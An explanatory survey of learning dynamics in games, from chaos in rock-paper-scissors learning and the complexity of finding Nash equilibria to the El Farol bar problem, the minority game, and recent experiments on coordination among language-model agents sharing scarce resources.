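In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer studied two players learning rock-paper-scissors who had perfect memory and adjusted their play smoothly. One player's gain was the other's loss. As *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) recounts, this keeps a certain quantity constant during learning, as energy is constant in planetary motion. Play therefore neither reaches the equilibrium nor spirals away from it. Some starting points lead to regular orbits and others to chaotic ones, and the two kinds of starting point are so finely interwoven that nobody can tell in advance which orbit will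 result.

Matching pennies can't produce chaos under smooth adjustment. Each player has only one probability to adjust, so play traces a path on a flat surface, and such a path can't cross itself. In rock-paper-scissors, each player has two probabilities to adjust, so play moves in four dimensions, where chaos is possible.

Galla and Farmer investigated whether chaos was typical of complicated games or limited to a few. They gave two players a choice of 50 moves each, which makes 2,500 combinations, and drew both players' payoffs for every combination from a normal distribution with mean zero. The payoffs stayed fixed while the players learned. Across many such games, they varied α and the correlation between the two players' payoffs. At a correlation of −1, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and at 0, the payoffs are unrelated.

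Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the work to more players. Together the two studies give roughly this picture:

| Payoffs | Short memory (high α/β) | Long memory (low α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Positively correlated | One resting point | Several resting points |
| Negatively correlated | One resting point | Mostly chaos |

Regular cycles are common near the boundaries between regions, particularly when payoffs are almost unrelated. Some games looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a short simulation may not show whether a game will settle.

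When players' interests are aligned, a move that helps one tends to help the other, so learning reinforces combinations of moves that work well for both. There may be several such combinations, and which one the players reach depends on where they start. If their interests are opposed, a player who improves its own result tends to worsen the other's, which gives the other a reason to change its move.

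Two-player games of pure opposition are an exception. When players adjust smoothly, the constant quantity that Sato and colleagues found keeps play from spiralling in or out, so even slight forgetting brings it to rest. The chaotic region grows as the correlation between the players' payoffs rises from −1 towards 0. Galla and Farmer found the most complicated behaviour at around −0.6 and wrote that they didn't know why.

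In the chaotic games, players dropped some moves almost completely and later used them heavily. Their total payoffs had calm periods broken by bursts of large changes, as returns in financial markets do. Galla and Farmer suggest that such bursts may be a general property of complicated games. The resemblance is weak evidence about real markets, because other mechanisms produce bursts too.

Chaos also weakens the argument that alert traders will remove any pattern. A strawberry farmer can exploit a two-year price cycle after seeing it a few times. But in the most complicated games, a player would need an unrealistic amount of data to forecast an opponent from past play, so even an alert player would have little to exploit. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method based on past data.

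### More players make settling harder

With more than two players, Sanders and colleagues calculated the boundary of the stable region for games with a very large number of moves. If payoffs are unrelated, learning comes to a single resting point only when

α/β > √(e(*p* − 1)),

where *p* is the number of players, e is about 2.72 and payoffs are in standardised units. The ratio must exceed 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. Each player's payoffs depend on what everyone else does. If the others' changes are unrelated, their combined effect grows roughly with the square root of their number, and forgetting has to counteract all of it.

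Memory loss can't exceed 100%, so for any given intensity of choice, with enough players no level of memory loss makes play stable. Even games of pure opposition can be chaotic with three or more players, although with two players they settle if there is any forgetting at all.

The calculation is more reliable for two players than for many. A game with ten players and ten moves each would need a hundred billion random payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues simulated at most five players, with only four moves each in the five-player games. The predicted boundary followed the simulated one but was somewhat off, probably because the theory assumes infinitely many moves. The model also assumes that each player's payoff depends on the exact move every other player chose. In many markets a trader responds mainly to a price that sums up everyone's behaviour, which could make learning easier.

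### Why does learning fail in some games?

A best reply is the move that earns a player the most against the opponent's latest move. In matching pennies, Alice wins if the two coins match and Bob wins if they differ. If Alice shows heads, Bob's best reply is tails. Alice then does best by switching to tails, Bob by switching to heads, and Alice by returning to heads. Larger games can contain several such loops. They can also contain pairs of moves that are best replies to each other, and play would stop at such a pair.

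In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) tested whether these loops predict when learning will fail. For each game, they divided the number of moves in loops by that number plus the number of stopping points. A game with one loop of two moves per player and one stopping point scores two-thirds. They generated 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player and ran six learning rules on each game from 100 starting points, including one rule in which players anticipate their opponent's next strategy.

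For every rule, the score explained more than three-quarters of the variation in how often learning failed (an R-squared above 0.75) when results were averaged over games with similar loops. The score couldn't predict with certainty whether a particular game would settle, and the six rules often led to different results in the same game.

Loops are common in complicated games. With ten moves per player and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, 97.3% of games had at least one loop. With 30 moves per player and unrelated payoffs, 84% had at least one loop and 36% had no stopping point.

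In the 2018 study, stronger opposition makes settling less likely, whereas Galla and Farmer found that pure opposition makes it easier. The size of the players' steps probably explains the difference. Galla and Farmer's players adjusted very gradually, while those in the 2018 study had a far higher intensity of choice and so overshot, as Alice and Bob did.

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily end the cycling. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (2013), Frey and Goldstone had groups of people play a relative of rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups fell into stable cycles, although some economists had argued that this sort of reasoning would bring people to equilibrium. Players thought about two steps ahead and learned to think a little further each session.

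### What can no learning rule do?

The failures so far belong to particular rules, but Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that a large class of rules also fails. No smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule based only on current play leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on what everyone is doing and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. Most learning rules are like this, since a shop can see its rival's price more easily than its rival's costs.

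One of their proofs uses three players who each choose between two options. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each option half the time. A slight change in the third player's payoffs shifts the first player's equilibrium mix to 52–48 and leaves the others at 50–50. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must let the first player stay at 52–48 in the changed game. But the first player doesn't know the third's payoffs, so the rule must also let the first player stay at 52–48 in the original game, where that isn't the equilibrium.

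The same reasoning applies to all three players, so one who drifts away from 50–50 while the others stay there has no incentive to return. So under smooth learning rules, if play moves towards the equilibrium in some directions, it must move away from it in others.

Randomness partly solves this problem. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can be sure of eventually reaching an equilibrium in which each player sticks to one action, if one exists. But the method is a kind of search, which can take a very long time in a large game.

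Milionis and colleagues found a variant of rock-paper-scissors for which no deterministic rule based only on current play leads to equilibrium from every starting point, even if players can take each other's payoffs into account. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of strategies has no hole in it. Moving every starting point onto the loop would be like pulling a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it, which is impossible. With an adapted definition of convergence, the result also covers approximate equilibria, in which a player could still gain up to about 0.09 by changing strategy, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

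The variant depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost no games have. In games without such ties, some rules always reach equilibrium. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) describe one in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, which is to choose an equilibrium and have everyone move towards it. But someone has to find the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule can both converge in all games without ties and be quick to compute at each step, unless finding equilibria is easy. They have results of this kind for three families of rules, but not for rules in general.

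### How hard is an equilibrium to find?

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium. Computer scientists later showed that finding one is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD can be explained by picturing someone at the start of a one-way corridor with no junctions in a finite building. The corridor must end somewhere, but it may pass through an astronomical number of rooms, and the person can see only the neighbouring ones. PPAD is the class of problems no harder than finding such an end. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class, which *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) says would be surprising.

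This affects markets because a group of interacting agents is a kind of computation. If no fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium exists, the agents can't reliably find one quickly just by playing, however capable each one is. The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that equilibrium is hard to find in any particular market.

An approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than some small fixed amount by changing strategy, is easier to find. Some approximate equilibria use only a few moves per player, so a program can try all small combinations. With *n* moves, this takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps for a fixed level of accuracy, up to a constant in the exponent. For 1,000 moves, with logarithms to base 2, that is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10⁹ for a method whose time grows as *n*³. The best fast methods guarantee much less accuracy. *Hardness Amplification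 for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they limit a player's possible gain to about 0.31 in two-player games and 0.5 in three-player games, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

Requiring less than an equilibrium doesn't always make a solution easier to compute. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) show in *The computational intractability of not worst-responding* that finding an outcome in which no player chooses their worst reply to the others is as intractable as finding an equilibrium in which no player randomizes.

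In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a well-known assumption about computing time, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It held that solving the logic puzzle 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time for *n* variables as 2 to the power of roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is only slightly below exponential. The refutation has different consequences for different results about equilibrium:

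- PPAD-completeness never depended on ETH, so it is unaffected.
- Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that time close to *n*^(log *n*) is necessary for some fixed accuracy. That proof assumes ETH for PPAD, a separate hypothesis about the corridor problem. Deng and colleagues note that the new algorithms don't directly contradict it, partly because it already allows for savings of this size.
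- Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved a similar bound for approximate equilibria that also give the players close to the best possible total payoff. They assumed ordinary ETH, so their proof has lost its premise.

Brunner and colleagues show that many bounds based on ETH still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. The third result could probably be recovered this way. The second result still stands, although it would be reasonable to trust ETH for PPAD a little less now that the related and better-known ETH has turned out to be false.

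Other recent work has strengthened the case that approximate equilibria are hard to find. In *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) showed that exhaustive search is close to the best possible method as the required accuracy increases, if two conjectures, ETH for PPAD and PCP for PPAD, are true. Deng and colleagues cite an OpenAI preprint that reports a proof of PCP for PPAD.

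### Reasons to expect settling

Agents can reach weaker kinds of equilibrium by following simple learning rules. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by making the best single choice every time. Rules that drive average regret to zero are easy to run and don't require knowing anyone else's payoffs. When all agents use them, the record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

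Suppose two food trucks choose each morning between a square and a station. A truck alone at the square earns $100, and a truck alone at the station earns $60. If they meet, each earns $30 at the square or $20 at the station. They follow a shared calendar that assigns them different places and swaps them every day, so each averages $80. If one truck kept following the calendar, the other would average $65 by always going to the square and $40 by always going to the station. Neither truck can earn more by always choosing the same place, so the calendar is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

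This is a weak standard. If the calendar also told both trucks to stay at home one day in twenty, each would average $76, still better than any fixed choice, even though either truck could earn $100 by going to the square on those days. A correlated equilibrium rules this out by requiring each instruction to be worth following once the truck has seen it. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that some uncoupled rules do lead to correlated equilibria. But the trucks still move every day, even if the overall record of their choices can settle.

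In some games, the players eventually stop changing their choices. Suppose ten delivery vans choose between two identical roads, where a trip takes as many minutes as there are vans on the road. If eight vans are on one road and two on the other, a van that switches to the emptier road cuts its trip from eight minutes to three. For each road, we can add the whole numbers from 1 up to the number of vans on it, then combine the two sums. The total is 39 before the switch and 34 after it, a drop of exactly the five minutes the van saved. Each further improvement lowers the total again until the vans are split five and five, where no van can gain by switching. Games with such a total are called potential games, and players who take turns improving their own results always reach equilibrium in them.

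The vans have to take turns switching roads. If all eight on the busy road switched at once, the other road would have ten, and they could all switch back the next day. The minority game, covered in the next section, is built on this problem. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes chaos among learners whose interests are strongly aligned but who adjust in steps of fixed size. The chaos leaves them worse off on average than equilibrium would, whereas players in Sato and colleagues' version of rock-paper-scissors lose nothing on average from chaos.

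Changing the learning rule can also help. Milionis and colleagues cite several rules that reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In one of them, optimistic mirror descent, players respond to a forecast of the next payoff, which would reduce the overshooting that sent Alice and Bob outward.

AI agents may also fall outside Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem by becoming coupled. Two agents that tell each other their payoffs, or read each other's code, have information that the theorem assumes they lack. Contracts can also change the payoffs. If each food truck agreed to pay the other $110 for going out on a stay-at-home day, neither would gain by breaking the calendar. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half in jest, that coordination has to appear either in the kind of equilibrium or in the process of reaching it. Agents that communicate can coordinate during that process.

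This works best when the agents have something to gain together. Alice and Bob have nothing to agree on, and each would profit from misleading the other. Sharing information doesn't guarantee success either, since disclosing everyone's exact values made most of the language-model auctions described earlier less efficient. Shops that coordinate well may also settle into a cartel.

### Are real economies like random games?

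An obvious weakness of the chaos results is that nobody plays random games. In a random game, neighbouring moves have unrelated payoffs, whereas charging $5.00 or $5.01 for strawberries earns nearly the same profit. Companies and regulators also design many markets deliberately.

The relationship between the players' payoffs makes a big difference. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, compare several types of random games. When the players' payoffs are identical, there are no loops of best replies. With ten moves per player, their formulas give these games an average of 5.3 stopping points, where neither player can gain by switching moves. When one player's gain is the other's loss, only about one in 9,000 games of the same size has a stopping point.

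Even a little common interest can be enough for agents to reach an equilibrium. Karelas and colleagues cite work on large two-player games in which the players' payoffs from each outcome are identical with some fixed probability and independent otherwise. However small that probability, players who take turns giving best replies almost always reach a point where neither wants to change. The order of moves also matters in games with many players. If such a game has an equilibrium in which no one randomizes, players usually reach one by moving in random order but rarely by moving in a fixed rotation.

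But not all structure helps. Scarf's three-fruit economy was highly structured, and its prices still circled. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) studied games between two teams whose members share a goal but can't coordinate perfectly. Two competing firms that each run many separate agents might fit this description. Finding an equilibrium in these games is also PPAD-complete.

Experiments with people give some support to the chaos results. Galla and Farmer report that the memory loss and intensity of choice estimated from human play would often put people in or near the chaotic region. But most of those experiments used small games, so applying the estimates to games with many moves is a large extrapolation.

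Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer compare the problem to one in ecology. In the 1970s Robert May showed that large ecosystems with random interactions tend to be unstable, yet many real ones have lasted a very long time. Ecologists concluded that real ecosystems are unusual and have been trying to work out what makes them so ever since. Long-established markets may be unusual in the same way, because people tend to repair or abandon the ones that don't work. There has been little time for people to do this with markets of AI agents.

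## What happens when many AI agents want the same scarce thing?

When eight delivery vans leave a busy road at the same moment for the same alternative route, the congestion moves with them. The reasoning behind each switch is sound, and it fails only because it sends the other seven vans the same way at the same time. Electric cars looking for a charger, or programs competing for network capacity, could face this problem every few minutes. Economists have studied such problems since at least the 1970s, and two simple games from the 1990s later drew in physicists.

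### A bar that nobody can predict

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) sets the problem in El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each Thursday, a hundred people each decide whether to go. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 turn up, and otherwise would rather have stayed at home. They can't talk beforehand and know only how many people came in past weeks.

Suppose they all use the same forecasting method. If it predicts that 40 people will come, all 100 go. If it predicts 80, nobody goes. The forecast is wrong either way, and any confident forecast that everyone shares will fail for the same reason, however sophisticated the method. In the strawberry market, by contrast, the $5 forecast came true when every farmer held it.

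Arthur therefore gave his simulated agents different methods. He wrote several dozen simple ones and gave each agent a few at random. Each agent uses whichever of its methods has been most accurate so far. If the last five weeks' attendance was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, "the same as last week" predicts 35 and "the same as two weeks ago" predicts 22, so agents using those methods go. "The same as five weeks ago" predicts 76, so agents using that method stay home.

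Average attendance always converged to 60. On average, about 40% of the methods in use predicted more than 60 people and about 60% predicted fewer, but the methods in each group kept changing. Arthur compares this to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go. The split corrects itself. If 70% of the active methods predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would go, so methods that predicted around 30 would gain credibility and attendance would recover. Regular cycles didn't last either, because agents who noticed one stayed home when they expected a crowd.

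An average attendance of 60 is weaker evidence of coordination than it seems, since a bar that attracts 20 people one week and 100 the next also averages 60. Challet, Marsili and Ottino (2003), in *Shedding light on El Farol*, call the average's convergence to 60 trivial. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) attributes it to Arthur's methods having no overall bias towards high or low forecasts.

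Arthur expected that smarter agents would produce much the same result. Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, tested this with agents that invented new methods. Each agent had ten formulas for predicting attendance. Before every decision, it went through ten rounds of varying them at random and keeping those that best fitted the previous 12 weeks. Over 300 simulations of almost 19 years each, attendance averaged about 56, and none settled around 60. The agents' efforts to forecast one another more than tripled the swings in attendance. The standard deviation was 17.6 people in a typical run, but it would have been 4.9 if all 100 agents had ignored the past and gone with a probability of 60%.

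People seem to handle this kind of problem reasonably well. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments in which people decided whether to enter a market with limited room. The total number of entrants came close to the market's capacity, although individual behaviour was hard to predict.

### The minority game

In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the bar problem into a simpler game. An odd number of agents, *N*, each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Everyone can see which side won in each of the last *m* rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each possible history, so if *m* is 3, there are eight histories and 256 strategies. Each agent receives two strategies at random and always uses the one that would have done better so far.

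With 101 agents, a split of 51 to 50 is a Nash equilibrium for a single round, because a loser who switched sides would make the other side the majority and still lose. But this split leaves 51 losers, and the "dust is never settled", as Moro writes in *The Minority Game*. In simulations, the agents keep switching sides.

Researchers measure this movement by its volatility. Let *A* be the number of agents on one side minus the number on the other. Volatility is the variance of *A* divided by the number of agents, *N*. It equals 1 if every agent chooses by flipping a coin. Lower volatility means more winners, because the smaller side, which wins, is then closer to half of the agents.

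Volatility turns out to depend almost entirely on the ratio 2^*m*/*N*, the number of possible histories divided by the number of agents. Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, found three regimes, which look like this for 101 agents:

| Rounds remembered | Ratio 2^*m*/*N* | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 | Much higher than with coin-flipping |
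| 6 | 0.63 | At its lowest, and below coin-flipping |
| 16 | 649 | Close to coin-flipping |

Across populations of different sizes, they found the lowest volatility at a ratio of about 0.5. *Econophysics* (2009) gives the critical value as 0.34.

Savit and colleagues explain the first regime by following a single history. The first time it occurs, the agents split roughly evenly. Suppose the left side wins. Every table that lists left for that history gains a point. The next time that history occurs, any agent with at least one such table tends to use it. With two random tables each, about three-quarters of the agents have one, so they crowd onto the left and lose. The tables that list right then gain a point, the scores are level again, and the process starts over.

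According to *Minority Games* (2008), each side in this crowded regime is equally likely to win after any history that the agents can remember, so the history doesn't help them predict the winner. Savit and colleagues call such a market efficient, because the agents' competition has removed every pattern they could have used. The market is still badly coordinated, with more agents losing than if they had flipped coins. When the ratio is above the critical value, the history does help to predict the winner, and some agents win more than half the time.

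We can loosely think of the two sides as buying and selling, since sellers do well when most agents want to buy. But Moro points out that the game has no price, and in most markets a rising price discourages some buyers. The game better fits chargers, roads and networks that are free or have a fixed price.

### Crowds and anti-crowds

Every table in the minority game has an exact opposite, which prescribes the other side after every history. Johnson and Hui (2003), in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Collective Dynamics in Competitive, Multi-Agent Populations and Networks*, call the agents using a table a crowd and those using its opposite an anti-crowd. The two always choose different sides, so they cancel each other out as far as their numbers match. If *n* agents use a table and *n′* use its opposite, the variance of *A* is approximately the average of

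Σ (*n* − *n′*)²,

where the sum covers a representative set of such pairs. Suppose 76 of 101 agents use one table and 25 use its opposite. The variance is then 51², or 2,601, compared with 101 for coin-flipping. If the numbers are 51 and 50, the variance is only 1.

This explains all three regimes. When there are few tables and many agents, a huge crowd uses the table with the best record, while hardly any agents use its opposite, which has the worst record. With more tables, many agents hold only poorly rated ones, so the anti-crowds grow and cancel most of the crowds. With a vast number of tables, two agents rarely hold the same table or opposite ones, so each acts independently, as if flipping a coin.

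The variety of the agents' strategies therefore matters more than the quality of any one. Copies of one language model that read the same history might resemble a population with very few strategy tables. Arthur asked what would happen at El Farol if everyone had the same set of methods, and experiments with language models come close to testing this.

### Can randomness break up a crowd?

In theory, agents can easily reduce volatility by being less consistent. *Generalized strategies in the Minority Game* shows that if agents choose between their tables partly at random, instead of always using the one with the better record, crowds and anti-crowds cancel each other more completely. Volatility can then fall below the level that coin-flipping would produce, even in the crowded regime.

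Agents can do better still by adjusting the randomness to the size of the imbalance. Suppose 70 of 101 agents are on the left and 31 are on the right, so 19 should move. If each agent on the left switches with probability 19/70, 19 will move, give or take four, and the next round will be much closer to an even split. *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games* (2011) proposes a rule of this kind and argues that no individual can gain by breaking it while the others follow it.

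Even agents that can only guess the size of the imbalance can use such rules. *Continuous transition of social efficiencies in the stochastic strategy Minority Game* (2011) reports that the rules bring the fluctuations close to zero in a time that grows only with the logarithm of *N*. Once the split is 51 to 50, the same 51 agents would keep losing, so in one version two agents choose at random in every round. This is enough to make all the agents alternate between winning and losing.

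These rules require each agent to act with a specific probability. A line of code can do this easily, but *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) concludes from earlier research that language models can't reliably carry out randomised strategies without some additional mechanism.

### Language models at El Farol

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside, and only those inside could tell. Agents could message others nearby. The prompt described the bar but gave the agents no goal.

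The agents went to the bar anyway, often inviting others along. In all ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance tended to settle slightly above the limit, which left the bar uncomfortable for everyone in it. Attendance was still much steadier than in Fogel's simulations. Agents did respond to the crowding. Those inside stayed where they were in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when it wasn't. One agent repeatedly went outside to make room for the others, but agents who had already been inside for a long time tended to remain. Because nobody had asked the agents to avoid crowds, the overcrowding is better evidence that they learned sociable habits from human writing than that they can't coordinate.

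In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents decided each round whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent scored a point if it requested a unit and demand stayed within capacity, or if it held back and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents were given the capacity, the number of players and the recent demand. They couldn't communicate, and most had a personality prompt, such as "optimist" or "contrarian".

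With four agents and room for two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for the smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). If each agent had flipped a coin to decide whether to make a request, the figure would have been 31.25%. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs with large and small models also used different personality prompts and different ways of adding randomness, so model size may not explain the gap.

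The personality prompts greatly changed how often agents overloaded the system. In games with three agents and room for one, all using large models, groups of cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and groups of optimists in 89%. Contrarians, whose prompt told them to do the opposite of what most people would do, still overloaded it in 70%, because agents who all try to be different in the same way often make the same choice.

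The random baseline sets a high standard, because selfish players wouldn't follow it. In the four-agent game, holding back earns a point only if all three of the others make a request. If each of them requests half the time, an agent does better by always requesting. In the Nash equilibrium where all four use the same odds, each requests 65% of the time, which overloads the system in 57% of rounds. The small models came close to that overload rate, so they weren't obviously worse than rational, self-interested players, but the large models were. Mori and Johnson chose their baseline because they were concerned with the safety of the shared system rather than individual scores. It is reasonable for that purpose, but an operator would need some way to make the agents follow it.

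None of the groups that Mori and Johnson identified among their 154 agents behaved like the baseline. Nearly half the agents made requests in about 85% of rounds and rarely succeeded. Another quarter made requests in about 20% of rounds and went without the resource for streaks of up to 73 rounds on average. In a real system, an operator might not notice the second group, because a device that rarely makes requests doesn't cause an overload.

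### A crossover at half capacity

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used models small enough to run on a cheap device. Seven agents shared six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. The agents did no reasoning. Each model took a list of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4," and predicted the next number. Separate code converted the prediction into the probability that demand would stay within capacity. A "follower" agent then tried to use the resource with roughly that probability, while an "anti-follower" did roughly the opposite.

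Johnson built up the population in stages. In the simplest version, each agent tried to use the resource with probability *C*/*N*, where *C* is the capacity and *N* is the number of agents. Later versions added learning, then different models, then both. The most elaborate also sorted agents into "tribes" with similar dispositions. Each version that used the actual models ran for 500 rounds with 20 random seeds at every capacity from one to six.

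The ranking reversed when capacity was about half the population. Below that point, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least, while above it, the populations that combined different models with learning had almost no overload. The ranking reversed at a similar point in populations of 11 and 15 agents. Johnson attributes the reversal to group size. Agents usually formed two opposing groups of three, plus a loner, and a group of three fits within a capacity of four but not within a capacity of two.

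At a capacity of one, the most elaborate population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, while its followers won 84.2% of theirs. The scoring, which is the same as Mori and Johnson's, counts staying away from an overloaded resource as a win. The followers must have won mostly this way while the anti-followers overloaded the resource, so they seldom got to use it.

Below the crossover, the simple agents had an important advantage because their access probability of *C*/*N* was already correct, while the other agents knew neither the capacity nor how many competitors they had. With seven agents and room for one, that probability keeps overload down to 26% of rounds. The result shows how useful it is to know the capacity, but it doesn't show that simple agents are better. Identical agents that had to learn for themselves did worst of all under scarcity. Johnson advises that seven electric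 cars sharing two chargers should run identical cheap software, but this would work only if somebody had first given the software the right access probability.

The advantage of the elaborate populations above the crossover also depends partly on how success is defined. With room for five, coin-flippers who aim to fill every place overload the resource in 36% of rounds. The tribal agents rarely overloaded it, but typically only three or four of them used it, which wasted some capacity. The paper's title refers to intelligence, but the experiment varied diversity, learning and grouping, not how well any model could reason. Code outside the models created the tribes, so Johnson leaves open whether such agents would form them on their own.

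### What is the best model worth once everyone has it?

A company might buy the strongest model to outwit competitors using weaker ones. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, used the minority game to study how this advantage changes as more competitors buy the same model. They call agents running the stronger model "frontier" agents and the rest "secondary" agents.

Suppose that after a given history the secondary agents lean to the left, choosing it with probability ½ + ε. On average, each adds (½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε to the left side's lead. Frontier agents notice the lean and choose the right with probability *q*, so each subtracts 2*q* − 1 from that lead. If frontier agents make up a share *f* of the population, the two effects balance when

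(1 − *f*) × 2ε = *f* × (2*q* − 1).

Solving for *f* gives the threshold

*f** = 2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1).

If ε = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. In a population of 100, the 75 secondary agents give the left an average lead of 15, which the 25 frontier agents cancel exactly. Frontier agents tend to win when there are fewer of them than this, because the right side is then usually in the minority. When there are more, they turn the right into the majority. A better model lowers the threshold, to 17% if frontier agents never misjudged the lean (*q* = 1).

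Beyond the threshold, the outcome depends on whether frontier agents take one another into account. Winners receive 1 point and losers lose 1. If half of a very large population uses the frontier model and those agents all keep following the same rule, they lose an average of 0.6 points a round while secondary agents gain 0.2. Chong and colleagues call this herding. The alternative is sharing, in which as many frontier agents choose the right as can while keeping it in the minority. Frontier agents then gain an average of 0.2 points a round and secondary agents lose 0.2. Sharing is stable because no loser could win by switching sides, but some frontier agents must lose each round, and nothing in the game determines which.

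Private coin flips could solve this, since each flip weakens the block's combined effect, but agents need to flip more often as their model becomes more common. With the same values of ε and *q*, frontier agents need to replace their rule with a coin flip just over two-thirds of the time when they are half the population. When they are 90% of it, they need to do so just over 96% of the time, so they hardly use the model they paid for, and the remaining gain is tiny.

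### Eleven agents and one pair of models

Chong and colleagues tested this with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the frontier model and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the secondary one. Each agent saw the winning sides and its own results from the last three rounds. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and they analyzed the last 50. The table shows how many more points per round the frontier agents earned than the secondary ones, and what each theory predicts for a group of this size.

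| Frontier agents (of 11) | Measured | If they herd | If they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The results are much closer to herding than to sharing. The advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13, close to the 0.14 that the formula predicts from separate estimates of ε and *q*. When all 11 agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, volatility was 2.59 times the coin-flipping level, and each agent lost an average of 0.40 points a round, compared with 0.26 when all used Flash-Lite. The ratio of possible histories to agents was 0.73 (8 to 11), close to where Savit's much simpler programs coordinated best.

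However, the reversal with six agents doesn't show that the stronger model had worked out what the others were doing. If six of the 11 agents follow the same rule, whatever it is, they form the majority on whichever side they choose. Chong and colleagues calculated that a rule unrelated to the crowd's lean would produce a gap of −0.28, nearly the same as herding. A lone frontier agent's success would be the clearest sign that the model could read the crowd, but its advantage of 0.11 had a standard error of 0.13. The lone agent also lost points on average, though fewer than its rivals.

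In a second set of games, the researchers gave every agent a private random number each round, which it could use or ignore. With two or six frontier agents, their choices became less alike, but with three the similarity barely changed. The numbers didn't restore the advantage in any of these groups, and the lone frontier agent lost its small lead.

One explanation is that agents randomised regardless of how crowded their side was likely to be. By the theory above, a fixed amount of randomness wastes the advantage when frontier agents are rare and only reduces the loss when they are common. Judging by the logs, though, the agents may simply have made little use of the numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices matched the rule of choosing side A whenever the number was below one half in 58% of cases, and Flash-Lite's matched it in 52%, where chance alone would give 50%. Flash-Lite mentioned the number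 in 88% of its explanations but seldom acted on it.

This therefore tested whether language models will randomise when given the means, and it leaves open whether randomising works. Using software to override some of a model's decisions would test that more directly. Mori and Johnson tried a version of this by reversing their agents' final choice 15% of the time, and found that it kept behaviour more varied than relying on the randomness in how models generate text. Using different models might also help, although Chong and colleagues cite evidence that different language models make more similar choices as they become more capable.

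The pilot can't establish the threshold for markets in general. Each result rests on one to three games, and the predicted threshold of 0.14 could plausibly have been anywhere between 0.07 and 0.25. The researchers could barely distinguish Flash-Lite's lean from no lean at all. They didn't test groups with four or five frontier agents, so the loss could begin anywhere in that gap. With only 11 players, each agent makes up 9% of the market, whereas a real market might have thousands of participants who come and go. Both models came from the same company, and newer ones have since replaced them. Chong and colleagues suggest testing a large block of agents on a mid-range model, which would help show whether the losses come from sharing a model or from something particular to the strongest one.

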